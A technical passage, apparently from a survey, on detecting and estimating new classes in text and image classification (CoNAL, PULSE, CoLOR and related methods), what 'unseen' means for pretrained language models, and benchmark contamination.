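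Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection may work in practice because real data and benchmarks often have favourable properties like these. Whether a minimum distance exists depends on how the classifier represents its inputs, and new classes in text are often hard to separate. Xu and colleagues report that examples from new classes usually look very similar on the surface to the training examples. All these theorems also assume that the developer sees only known-class data in training. In open-set label shift, the developer also has unlabelled test data, so the impossibility results do not directly apply.

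### Training on invented new classes

A developer who lacks examples of new classes could try to invent some. Xu and colleagues did this in their 2022 method, CoNAL. A language model supplied possible new classes and examples of them, and a much smaller classifier learned to be less confident on those examples.

They began by giving GPT-3 the names of the known classes and asking it to continue the list. For a dataset of emotions in tweets, it produced labels such as "curiosity" and "despair". The researchers filtered out synonyms of the known classes, and they also removed the name of the class they had held out for testing, to keep the test fair. They then gave a smaller language model, GPT-J, one example from each known class and asked it to write an example of one of the invented classes. After 100,000 such examples, they trained a BERT-base classifier with this loss:

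```
loss = average of −log p(correct class) over training examples
     + λ × average of max(0, c(generated) − c(training)) over pairs
```

Here c is the classifier's confidence (its highest probability), and λ was 1. The first line is the ordinary training penalty. The second line compares each generated example with each training example in the same batch and adds a penalty only if the generated one has higher confidence. If the training example has confidence 0.90, a generated example with confidence 0.95 adds 0.05, and one with confidence 0.60 adds nothing.

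The researchers tested the method on four datasets: questions (TREC-10), news articles (AGNews), emotions in tweets (Emotion) and relations between two entities in a sentence (TACRED). The table gives the AUROC in percent. The last two rows use real examples of the held-out classes, which a developer would not normally have.

| Training | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
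| Ordinary | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| CoNAL | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Same loss, real new-class examples | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |
| Outlier Exposure, real new-class examples | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

CoNAL never lowered accuracy on the known classes by as much as 0.2 points. On three of the four datasets, it made confidence a much better guide to whether an example was new. On TACRED, it only raised the result from slightly below chance to about chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on the types of the two entities. If a pair of types, such as a person and a city, occurred in only one known relation, the classifier may have assumed that any sentence with that pair expressed that relation. New-class examples in TACRED can be detected, since a classifier trained on real ones reached 89.0 (last row).

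Outlier Exposure, the earlier method in the last row, trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all known classes on outside examples. It worked best with real examples and poorly with generated ones. On TREC-10, accuracy on the known classes fell from 96.6% to 71.3%. When the researchers checked a sample of the generated examples for AGNews, 41% came from new classes and about half from known ones, but Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about all of them. CoNAL's loss is less strict, since it penalizes the classifier only when generated examples have higher confidence than real ones.

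Giving GPT-J the true name of the held-out class raised the average AUROC only from 79.4 to 80.6. Training on real examples with the same loss gave 88.0, so the quality of the generated examples limited performance more than the choice of class names did. These results, from GPT-3 and GPT-J, are a poor guide to the examples that current models would write, because current models are far stronger.

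### Open-set text classification since 2025

More recent classifiers are much better at rejecting messages from new classes, partly because they also train on examples that stand in for new classes. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two networks that turn a message into a vector, and trains only a small classifier on top of them, with about 1.5 million weights. The classifier has an extra output for "unknown". Half of the training examples for this output are unrelated questions from a public dataset, and the other half are blends of vectors from two different known classes. At test time, the classifier rejects a message if the highest known-class probability is below a threshold, which was 0.7 in the experiments.

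They tested it on BANKING77, the bank queries described earlier, with a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes known. They measured F1, which combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of unknown messages that the classifier rejected. The F1 score for unknown messages averaged 94.1 across the three settings, compared with 43.9 for a plain threshold on the softmax.

The average makes the task look easier than it is. With a quarter of the classes known, 3,520 of the 4,280 test messages are unknown, so a program that rejected everything would score about 90. The setting with three quarters of the classes known is more informative, because rejecting everything would score only about 63. DROID scored 91.2 there and the plain threshold 46.1. The unknown test messages also include 1,200 from a different dataset, which may be easier to recognise than held-out banking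 queries.

Rashwan and colleagues are also inconsistent about how they chose the threshold. They say they used only known-class data, but their description of the experiment includes 221 unrelated questions in the data they used to choose it. Developers could collect such questions in practice, so this doesn't invalidate the result, but the threshold did benefit from examples of what to reject.

Other researchers have recently tried to predict which decisions will be wrong, so that a person can check them. Erlygin and Zaytsev base their predictions on where a text lies in relation to the known classes and how ambiguous the text itself is. They measure success on a scale where 0 means picking decisions to check at random and 1 means finding all the errors first. With a threshold that let through 10% of new-class texts, their method scored 0.79 on questions from Yahoo Answers, compared with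 0.17 for a method that used only ambiguity. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, the scores were 0.73 and 0.52.

A follow-up, *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026), found a weakness in the earlier method, which summarised how far the probabilities had moved from their starting values. A second trained model was needed to turn this summary into a useful ranking. Without that model, the summary could rank correct decisions as more uncertain than wrong ones. On Yahoo Answers, its AUROC for finding wrong decisions was 0.18, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

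A three-class example shows one reason. Suppose the classifier starts from equal probabilities and ends with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one message, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The first set is further from equal, so by this measure it looks more certain. But choosing the most probable class is wrong half the time for the first message and only 40% of the time for the second.

The newer method scores the decision the system made. If the system gave a message a known label, the risk is the probability that the message belongs to a new class plus the probability that it belongs to a different known class. If the system abstained, the risk is the probability that the message belongs to any known class. The method adds a penalty for abstentions on texts whose vectors are unreliable, since a garbled message about a lost card can end up far from every known class and look new. It matched or beat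 the other methods in most text comparisons. It also clearly improved on the earlier method on five of nine image, audio and text benchmarks, by up to 0.19 on the same scale.

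## Estimating how common the new class is from unlabelled test data

The bank applies a confidence threshold to each message separately, but a batch of unlabelled messages also shows how often each kind of message occurs. Whether the bank can work out the class shares from these frequencies depends on what it assumes about the new class.

### When the data determine the shares

Suppose every message is one of three phrases, a, b or c. The table gives the probability of each phrase within each class, and its frequency in the test data when the true shares are 20% lost card, 50% failed transfer and 30% new class.

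| Phrase | Lost card | Failed transfer | New class | All test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.54 |

The bank knows the columns for the two known classes from its training data and the last column from counting test messages, but it can't see the new-class column. If it assumes that only lost-card messages contain phrase a and only failed-transfer messages contain phrase b, it can calculate:

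```
share of lost card       = 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2
share of failed transfer = 0.30 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5
share of new class       = 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3
```

All three shares are correct, even though every class produces phrase c.

Now suppose that the new class produces phrase a 20% of the time and phrase c 80% of the time. The true shares are the same as before, but the test frequencies become 0.22, 0.30 and 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.275, 0.5 and 0.225, which is wrong, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake:

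| | Lost card | Failed transfer | New class | Phrases a, b, c in the new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| Bank's answer | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both rows produce exactly the observed frequencies, so collecting more test messages would not help.

Liu and colleagues give a general way to construct many other solutions, which is to multiply each known class's share by the same fraction and count the removed messages as part of the new class. Halving the known classes' shares gives 10% lost card, 25% failed transfer and 65% new class. This fits the data equally well if the new class includes messages that look just like those about lost cards and failed transfers. Without further assumptions, the bank can only conclude that the new class makes up at least 22.5% of the test data.

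Garg and colleagues worked out which assumptions are enough. They state three conditions, each of which requires a set W of inputs that the new class never produces:

```
Weak positivity:    p_test(W | y = k+1) = 0, and on W the distributions
                    p(x | y = 1), ..., p(x | y = k) are linearly independent
Strong positivity:  p_test(W | y = k+1) = 0, and each known class has an input
                    in W that no other class produces
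Separability:       weak positivity holds, and W contains every input that
                    the known classes produce
```

Linear independence means that no known class's distribution on W is a weighted combination of the others, where weights can be negative.

Weak positivity is necessary for determining the class shares when every class appears in the test data. In the second version of the example, phrase b is the only one that the new class never produces, and one phrase is not enough to determine the shares of two known classes.

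Weak positivity isn't enough, because the bank doesn't know which inputs belong to W. Garg and colleagues show this with an example that has five possible inputs and two known classes. Class shares of 30%, 30% and 40% fit the test frequencies if the new class never produces the third and fourth inputs, but shares of 19%, 50% and 31% fit equally well if it never produces the first and second.

Strong positivity is sufficient, and the first version of the example satisfies it. The share of each known class is then

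```
share of class j = smallest value of p_test(x) ÷ p(x | y = j)
```

over the inputs that class j can produce. For "lost card", the ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2 at phrase a and 0.54 ÷ 0.2 = 2.7 at phrase c. Other classes can only add to the test frequency of a phrase, so every ratio is at least as large as the true share. It equals the true share where no other class contributes.

Separability is also sufficient. It lets the known classes overlap with each other but not with the new class. Suppose lost-card messages contain phrase a 80% of the time and phrase b 20% of the time, failed-transfer messages contain them 30% and 70% of the time, and the new class produces only phrase c. With the same shares as before, the test frequencies are 0.31, 0.39 and 0.30. The frequency of phrase c is the new class's share, and the other two come from solving

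```
0.8 × s + 0.3 × t = 0.31
0.2 × s + 0.7 × t = 0.39
```

which gives s = 0.2 for "lost card" and t = 0.5 for "failed transfer". Strong positivity fails here because neither known class has a phrase of its own.

Some problems that meet neither sufficient condition still have a unique solution, and Garg and colleagues left open the question of exactly which ones do. A more practical difficulty for the bank is that it may not be able to tell from the data whether a condition holds. In the second version of the example, the frequencies are consistent with strong positivity even though it is false. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether each known class has messages that no other class would produce.

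### How PULSE works

Real messages rarely repeat word for word, so the bank can't count phrases this way. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, counts classifier scores instead. It relies on strong positivity and starts by training an ordinary classifier on the labelled messages from the known classes.

Next, it estimates each known class's share of the test data. For "lost card", it picks a threshold on the classifier's probability for that class. If 40% of held-back labelled lost-card messages and 8% of held-back test messages score above the threshold, the estimated share is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2. This is the smallest-ratio calculation again, with high-scoring messages in place of phrase a.

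The threshold must be high enough that almost all messages above it are about lost cards. But if it is too high, few messages remain and the ratio becomes unreliable. PULSE therefore chooses the threshold that minimizes the ratio plus a penalty that grows as fewer labelled messages remain.

The simplest way to finish would be to estimate all k known shares like this and subtract their sum from one. This treats the task as k separate problems of learning from positive and unlabelled data, each comparing one known class with everything else. It works poorly when there are many classes, because the errors tend to go in the same direction. Ignoring random error, the estimate is

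```
true share + (1 − true share) × (fraction of other messages above the threshold
                                 ÷ fraction of class-j messages above it)
```

The added term is never negative, so these errors add up across the known classes. If lost-card messages make up 20% of the test data, and 40% of them and 1% of all other messages score above the threshold, their estimated share is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.01 / 0.4) = 0.22. With 50 known classes, overestimating each share by half a percentage point would lower the estimated share of the new class by 25 percentage points.

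PULSE uses these estimates only for the known classes' sizes relative to each other. Suppose it estimates 0.22 for "lost card" and 0.55 for "failed transfer", each 10% too high. Subtracting both from 1 would give the new class 0.23 instead of 0.30. Dividing each by their total, 0.77, gives the correct relative shares, about 0.29 and 0.71. The shares are exact only when all the estimates are off by the same percentage, and Garg and colleagues describe the step as a heuristic that they hope to replace.

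PULSE then resamples the training data to match these relative shares, so the resampled data look like the known part of the test data. The test data are therefore a mixture of messages like the resampled ones and messages from the new class. That leaves a single problem of learning from positive and unlabelled data, however many known classes there are.

To solve it, PULSE trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. Treating every test message as new would be a mistake, since 70% of them come from known classes and a large network can simply memorize them. PULSE instead alternates between two steps:

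1. It estimates the new class's share from the discriminator's scores, using the same threshold method.
2. It sets aside the test messages that look least new and trains the discriminator on the rest. If the estimated share is 30%, it keeps 300 of every 1,000 test messages as provisional examples of the new class.

The discriminator first trains on all the test messages, because the early estimates are poor. In a small experiment on artificial data, Garg and colleagues found that a model trained this way at first recognised the known examples in the unlabelled data, then gradually overfitted. Switching to the alternating procedure avoided this overfitting and improved accuracy further.

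Finally, PULSE combines the two networks. The new class's probability is one minus the discriminator's output, and the known classes divide the rest according to the original classifier, corrected for their new relative shares. For example, if the discriminator gives a message a 25% chance of being from a known class, and the corrected classifier gives 40% to lost card and 60% to failed transfer, the final probabilities are 10% lost card, 15% failed transfer and 75% new class.

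Garg and colleagues also prove that, if every known class has a threshold above which only its own examples score, the error in the estimated known shares shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, doubling the number of known classes requires eight times as much labelled data and four times as much unlabelled data to keep the same guarantee.

### The 2022 experiments

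The original experiments covered seven datasets: three of images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Entity30), newsgroup posts, cell data from mice, and medical images of skin conditions and breast tumours. Besides merging some classes into a new one, Garg and colleagues split each known class at random between training and test data, so its share changed too. The main image results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error in new share | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 error in new share |
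|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list classifier | 67.1% | – | 46.6% | – |
| DANCE (open-set domain adaptation) | 70.4% | 17.4 points | 47.3% | 28.0 points |
| Plain discriminator | 47.4% | 33.1 points | 45.8% | 4.6 points |
| k separate problems | 83.6% | 3.6 points | 36.3% | 29.8 points |
| PULSE | 86.1% | 0.8 points | 63.4% | 7.8 points |

Solving k separate problems means using one classifier for each known class and predicting the new class when all of them reject an image. This worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 but did worse on CIFAR-100 than a classifier that couldn't predict the new class. With many classes, the method predicted the new class far too often. On CIFAR-100, it recognised 99.1% of new-class images but only 22.6% of those from known classes.

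PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on all seven datasets. On the newsgroup posts, it reached 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for solving k separate problems and 39.3% for the fixed-list classifier. It also estimated the new class's share with the smallest error on six of the datasets. On the seventh, CIFAR-100, the plain discriminator, which assumes that the known classes keep their relative shares, had a smaller error.

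PULSE's separate accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10 they are 91.8% for known classes and 88.4% for the new one, so the overall figure of 86.1% seems too low, since it is below both. The known-class figure was probably measured without the option of choosing the new class.

The comparison with earlier methods for open-set domain adaptation, such as DANCE, also somewhat favoured PULSE. Those methods ran with default settings, and Garg and colleagues found that changing their thresholds and removing parts of their training objective improved them. The experiments also used old networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a small convolutional network for the newsgroup posts, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current networks would achieve with the same method.

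### Using a reference set

A developer can use outside examples to stand in for the new class, instead of requiring inputs that the new class never produces. *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It starts with a classifier for the known classes and a detector that gives each input a probability of belonging to one of those classes, and uses both without retraining either.

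The first of the three stages fixes a division by zero in the ordinary label-shift correction, which divides by each class's share of the training data. The detector's probabilities imply a starting proportion of new-class inputs, which can be calculated from the detector's average outputs on the training data and on the reference set. Using this proportion gives the new class a training share above zero.

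The second stage applies the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues to k+1 classes. It multiplies the detector's output by the classifier's probabilities to get a probability for each known class, and assigns the remaining probability to the new class.

The third stage adjusts the estimate for a detector that makes mistakes:

```
share of known classes = (average on test data − average on reference set)
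                         ÷ (average on training data − average on reference set)
```

Suppose the detector's average output is 0.9 on training messages, 0.2 on the reference set and 0.69 on test messages. The known classes then make up (0.69 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 70% of the test data, and the new class makes up the other 30%.

This calculation assumes that the detector's average score is the same for the real new class as for the reference set. Crypto withdrawals resemble failed transfers, so their average might be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The test average would then rise to 0.78, and the formula would give the new class a share of about 17%. The formula also assumes that either the detector's average score is the same for every known class or the known classes' shares relative to each other haven't changed.

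In their experiments, Ye and colleagues made the reference set by blending training images with random noise, so they needed no real examples of new classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, half of the test images belonged to new classes and came from similar datasets. The squared error of the estimates, averaged over classes, was 0.026 with a detector based on the classifier's highest raw score, compared with 0.168 for the ordinary iterative method, which doesn't allow for a new class.

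The results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. When half of the test images came from less similar datasets, the error with the same detector was 1.289, far below the ordinary iterative method's 9.656 but well above a simple baseline's 0.426. With one new image for every ten known ones, the error fell to 0.099, well below the baseline's error in that setting.

### Assuming a mathematical form for the new class

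Liu and colleagues let the new class overlap with the known classes everywhere, but they restrict the form of its distribution. They choose one known class as a baseline and assume that every other class, including the new one, satisfies

```
p(x | class j) = p(x | baseline) × exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x))
```

Here φ(x) is a list of features the developer chooses in advance, such as the measurements themselves or the output of a pretrained network. The method estimates α_j and β_j from the data. The baseline distribution can have any shape. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2, for example, fit this form because dividing the second by the first gives exp(2x − 2).

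The restriction rules out the alternative solutions made by mixing known classes into the new one. Mixing turns the new class's single exponential term into a sum of several different ones, which no longer has the required form. Liu and colleagues prove that if the classes are distinct, the features are not redundant and the new class is present, only one set of class shares fits.

They fit the model by alternating between two steps. They calculate the probability that each test input belongs to each of the k+1 classes, then use those probabilities as weights to refit the model and update the class shares. The fit never gets worse between rounds, but it can stop at a local optimum, so they recommend trying several starting points. They also derive confidence intervals for the shares, which they believe are the first valid ones for open-set label shift.

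The method was compared with PULSE on artificial data from four normal distributions, one of which was the new class with a 40% share. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical error in the new share was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. However, the design of the data favoured the new method, because normal distributions overlap everywhere, which violates PULSE's assumption, and these ones fit the exponential form exactly.

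A test on real data is more informative. The dataset describes mobile phones by 20 features and sorts them into four price ranges, and the researchers treated the most expensive range as the new class:

| Price range | True share | Liu and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.8% |

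PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was slightly closer, but its estimates for the known classes were far off. Its classification accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 94.5% for the new method. The new method's confidence interval for the new class's share was 38.7% to 44.2%.

Twenty features is far fewer than neural networks produce for text or images. Liu and colleagues leave to future work both data with many features and cases where the exponential form is wrong. Their intervals account for random variation in the data but not for a wrong model, so a narrow interval does not by itself show that the estimate is right.

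### When the known classes change too

All of these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. Chaudhari and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any change in the distribution of the known classes, which they call background shift, as long as every known-class input in the test data could also have occurred in training. To do this, they need a stricter assumption about the new class, which is that it does not overlap with the known classes at all. Phrase c in the first example and the ambiguous message "My money hasn't arrived" would both violate this assumption.

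Background shift can make known kinds of message look new to a discriminator trained to tell training messages from test messages. Suppose theft reports, a known kind, grow from 10% of the training data to 40% of the test data. With equal amounts of training and test data, a theft report has a probability of 0.8 of coming from the test data. With unlimited data, the discriminator would still rank crypto messages higher, because their probability would be 1. With limited data and a large network, it can wrongly rank theft reports above crypto messages.

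Their method, CoLOR, asks a different question:

```
minimize    the fraction of training messages flagged as new
subject to  flagging at least a fraction α of test messages
```

To flag theft reports, CoLOR would also have to flag the 10% of training messages that report thefts. It can flag crypto messages without flagging any training messages, because the training data contain none about crypto. The right value of α is unknown, so the network has a separate output for each of several candidate values, alongside its ordinary outputs for the known classes. CoLOR keeps the output that flags the most test messages while flagging less than 1% of held-back training messages. A kind of known message that made up less than 1% of the training data could fall within this limit, so CoLOR could still mistake it for a new class if it became common.

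Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the difference can be large in a simplified linear model with one known class, a small new class and more parameters than training examples. Under certain conditions, the discriminator's AUROC is below 50%, which is worse than chance, while a simplified version of CoLOR scores above 90%.

They then tested CoLOR on three datasets with background shift. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the known classes were indoor scenes whose subtypes changed in frequency, and the new class was an outdoor scene. In a set of Amazon reviews, the known classes were product categories whose balance of positive and negative reviews changed, and the new class was another product category. The table gives the AUROC followed by the area under the precision-recall curve, both in percent. The second measure summarizes what fraction of the flagged examples are really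 new, and random guessing scores about the new class's share of the test data.

| Dataset | Discriminator | PULSE | CoLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 91 / 54 | 73 / 15 | 98 / 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70 / 24 | 72 / 17 | 77 / 33 |
| Amazon reviews | 72 / 43 | 63 / 21 | 79 / 54 |

The new class made up about 7% of the test data on SUN397. For the other two datasets, the paper gives averages of 7% and 16% but is inconsistent about which dataset each figure describes. On all three datasets, the new class was much rarer than in the 2022 experiments, where it started at 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods get considerably worse as the new class becomes rarer.

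Without background shift, the discriminator did as well as CoLOR on SUN397, with both close to 100% on each measure, so CoLOR's advantage on that dataset came from handling the shift. On CIFAR-100, PULSE scored slightly higher than CoLOR (0.62 compared with 0.59) on a measure that combines detection with accuracy on the known classes. These measures test how well a method finds new-class examples, but a method can rank examples well and still misjudge how many are new.

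### Counting a class without naming it

If the assumptions hold, the bank can estimate that about 30% of its messages belong to a new class and pick out the messages most likely to belong to it. None of these methods can name the class "crypto withdrawal", because no label in the data contains that name. Someone at the bank has to read a sample of the messages to find out what customers are writing about.

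## What "unseen" means for a pretrained language model

A large language model has probably read about crypto withdrawals in pretraining, even if the bank has never labelled a message about them. Whether the class is "unseen" depends on what it is missing from:

- Absent from the task's labelled data. The bank has no labelled messages about the class. This is the sense that defines a new class in open-set label shift.
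- Absent from the prompt. The prompt does not show, name or describe the class.
- Absent from pretraining. The text that the model learned from did not mention the class.

A class can be unseen in one sense and familiar in another:

| Class | In the task's labelled data? | In the prompt? | In pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto withdrawals | No | Only if the user adds it | Yes |
| COVID-19, for the original GPT-3 | No | Only if the user adds it | No, but similar diseases were |
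| An invented object with a nonsense name | No | Only if the user adds it | No, but its parts may be familiar |

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) gives October 2019 as the latest date of the original GPT-3's training data, two months before the COVID-19 outbreak. The data contained nothing about the disease, but it did cover fevers, coughs and earlier coronaviruses, so a doctor could have described COVID-19 to the model using words that appeared in its training data. Models trained a few years later had a great deal of text about COVID-19 in their training data.

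Invented categories vary in how new they are. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, made images of 90 objects and gave each a nonsense name. Thirty were ordinary objects, such as a chair renamed "blomwich". Another 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and the last 30 were meant to resemble nothing real. Only the chair's name is new to a model, while both the name and the object are new in the last group.

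A class's absence from pretraining is hard to establish because most developers don't publish their training data. Adineera and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Before Naming*, call the classes in their task "novel" but add that any claim of absence from pretraining would require a separate check of the training data. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, used indirect evidence by comparing the accuracy of four models with random guessing on eleven image datasets. They took a small difference as a sign that the images were unlike the pretraining data. The difference was notably small on four medical datasets. But a low score may only mean that the task is hard. A model trained on a lot of text about tumours may still fail to identify one in a tissue sample.

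The term "zero-shot" is similarly ambiguous. Li and Flanigan note that some earlier work used it for predicting classes that never appeared in training, while most recent work uses it to mean that the model has seen no examples of the task.

### The argument that language models escape the problem

Unlike the bank's original classifier, a language model writes its answer token by token, so the probability of a whole label is a product:

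```
p(label | prompt) = p(first token | prompt)
                    × p(second token | prompt, first token) × ...
```

If the model assigns "crypto" a probability of 0.7 and then assigns "withdrawal" 0.9, the label "crypto withdrawal" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle write any label, even a made-up one. Training therefore doesn't fix a list of classes, and the ceiling on a fixed-list classifier's accuracy does not apply. The user can make the right label more likely by describing the class or showing examples of it in the prompt.

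This argument also applies to models that don't write text, as long as the list of classes comes with each request, so the user can change it at any time. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model of this kind. Each request gives Jev up to 255 options, with optional descriptions, and Jev returns a probability for each. The bank could add "crypto withdrawal" to its next request.

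Many tests count an answer outside the given list of classes as a mistake. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) measures how often models give such answers. Replacing these answers with similar classes from the list raised LLaVA-OV's accuracy by about nine percentage points but barely changed InternVL3.5's. Models therefore differ in how often they answer outside the list, and doing so doesn't show that a model has recognised a new class.

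### The objection and the reply

Whoever writes "crypto withdrawal" into the prompt already knows that the class exists, whereas in the original problem nobody had anticipated it. If the prompt also includes labelled messages, the task becomes few-shot classification (classifying from a handful of labelled examples), and the class is no longer new because those examples are labelled data for the task.

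*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection about models that match images to text. These models compare an image with a set of labels the user supplies, called the query set, and choose the closest. The paper argues that the query set replaces the list of training classes, so it redefines an open-set input as one whose class is not in the query set. It also notes that work on open-vocabulary object detection assumes that someone adds each new class to the query set.

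A user could try to list every conceivable class, but even a complete dictionary would not contain a disease that nobody has named yet. Miller and colleagues also found that adding more labels made their models less accurate. Those models predate 2025 and do not write text, so current language models may handle long lists better.

The objection does not apply when the model supplies the missing class name itself. If the prompt lists only lost cards and failed transfers, and the model answers "crypto withdrawal", it has predicted a class that the prompt didn't name. A model can do this because it answers in free text, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

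Even when someone has to name the new class, a language model saves time because it doesn't need retraining. Suppose 300 crypto messages arrive each day, staff take 30 days to notice them, and labelling examples and retraining a classifier takes another 14 days. By then, 44 × 300 = 13,200 crypto messages have arrived. If staff can edit a prompt on the day they notice, the total is 30 × 300 = 9,000. Prototype and nearest-neighbour classifiers also avoid retraining, but they need labelled examples, whereas a language model may need only a name or description.

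To handle the 9,000 messages that arrived before anyone noticed the new class, the bank still needs a model that abstains or suggests a new label, or a method that detects that class in unlabelled messages.

### Three prompt conditions

Experiments on new classes in language models fall into three conditions, according to what the prompt contains:

| Condition | What the bank's prompt contains about crypto withdrawals | What the user must have |
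|---|---|---|
| Shown with examples | A few labelled messages | Knowledge of the class and examples of it |
| Only named or described | The name, a description or both | Knowledge of the class |
| Not mentioned | Nothing | Neither |

When the prompt does not mention an input's class, it matters whether the model may decline to choose. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and gave it 150 named classes and an "out-of-scope" option. Without such an option, a model whose software permits only the listed labels has to choose one of them, as a fixed-list classifier does.

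Good performance in one condition doesn't guarantee good performance in another. For example, a model might label crypto messages correctly after seeing five examples, but label them as failed transfers when the prompt leaves out the crypto class.

### How experimenters try to exclude prior knowledge

The prompt conditions do not control for what a model learned in pretraining. To test whether a model can learn a class from the prompt alone, researchers must rule out earlier knowledge of that class.

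The simplest way to make a class unseen is to hold it out of an existing dataset, but this only keeps it out of the task's labelled data. Some researchers also remove it from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that removed image-text pairs whose text named a held-out object, such as a zebra, or whose image probably contained one. Afterwards, the language model inside the system could still answer "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?" The image filter also missed some toothbrushes, so the researchers added the spelling "tooth brush" to the text filter. They acknowledge that other, less direct leaks may remain.

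Arbitrary labels remove the information that a class name gives. If the prompt calls positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", the model has to work out from the examples which is which. But it can still use what it knows about positive and negative reviews, so the classes are not new to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, add that a model can succeed by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label, a skill it could have learned in training. Success with arbitrary labels therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new rule. For the bank, copying the label of a similar crypto message might be enough.

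With an invented concept, both the name and the thing it refers to can be new. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nonsense words so that a model cannot succeed by recalling memorised text. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) replaces the new word with a special placeholder token, so the spelling gives no clue to the word's meaning.

But a nonsense word can stand for a familiar idea. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses examples to teach models invented words for concepts such as flattery and single-sentence answers. Prior knowledge can also make models less likely to use a new name. In the experiments by Tür and colleagues, models used the nonsense names least often for ordinary objects, which already had names, and most often for objects meant to resemble nothing real. Even those objects may be partly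 familiar, since an image-generating model made the pictures.

The last approach is to use material published after the model's training data ends. This protects against copies of the test items in pretraining, but a newly published dataset can contain old text. LIAR2, a fake-news dataset released in 2024, contains statements from 2007 to 2023, so a model trained before 2024 could have had many of them in its training data. Data can also leak before publication. Li and Flanigan found that later GPT-3 models did unusually well on FOMC, a dataset released after the models' training data ended. They suggest that the dataset's creators had tested earlier GPT-3 models on it and that OpenAI may have used the submitted data to update its models.

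### Contamination of classification benchmarks

Contamination means that a model's training data contain a benchmark's test items, or material close enough to them to inflate the score. If a model has memorised the answers to BANKING77, for example, its score will overstate how well it handles messages it has never seen. General knowledge of a topic is different, because training on text about cryptocurrency should also help the model with the bank's real messages.

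*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items can enter a model's training data. Developers may collect benchmark files directly from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The data used to train models to follow instructions may contain similar questions and answers, and some developers add test items deliberately to raise their models' scores. A paraphrased or translated item also counts as seen.

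Li and Flanigan also describe "task contamination", in which the training data contain examples of the task but not necessarily the test items. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, some released before each model's training data ended and some after. On the older datasets, the models were more likely to beat a program that always gives the most common label. The newer datasets did not appear to be harder, since the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models showed no trend with release date. The newest of the 12 language models came out in March 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do with uncontaminated data.

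More recent work has tried to measure the effect by contaminating models on purpose. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A model with 1.3 billion weights, which the paper's checks had found uncontaminated, scored 29%. It scored about 40% after further training on related text, and about 95% after training on SST-2 itself.

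Memorised answers probably don't account for the whole increase. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so a model that scored 29% may often have failed to give a valid answer, and the extra training may have taught it how to respond. The researchers' correction for contamination reduces the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 94.6% to 30.7%, which is also worse than guessing. They warn that the corrected figure is not the model's true accuracy without contamination.

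Filtering out exact copies of test items is not enough to make them unseen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for differently worded equivalents of test items. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a coding benchmark. No single filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

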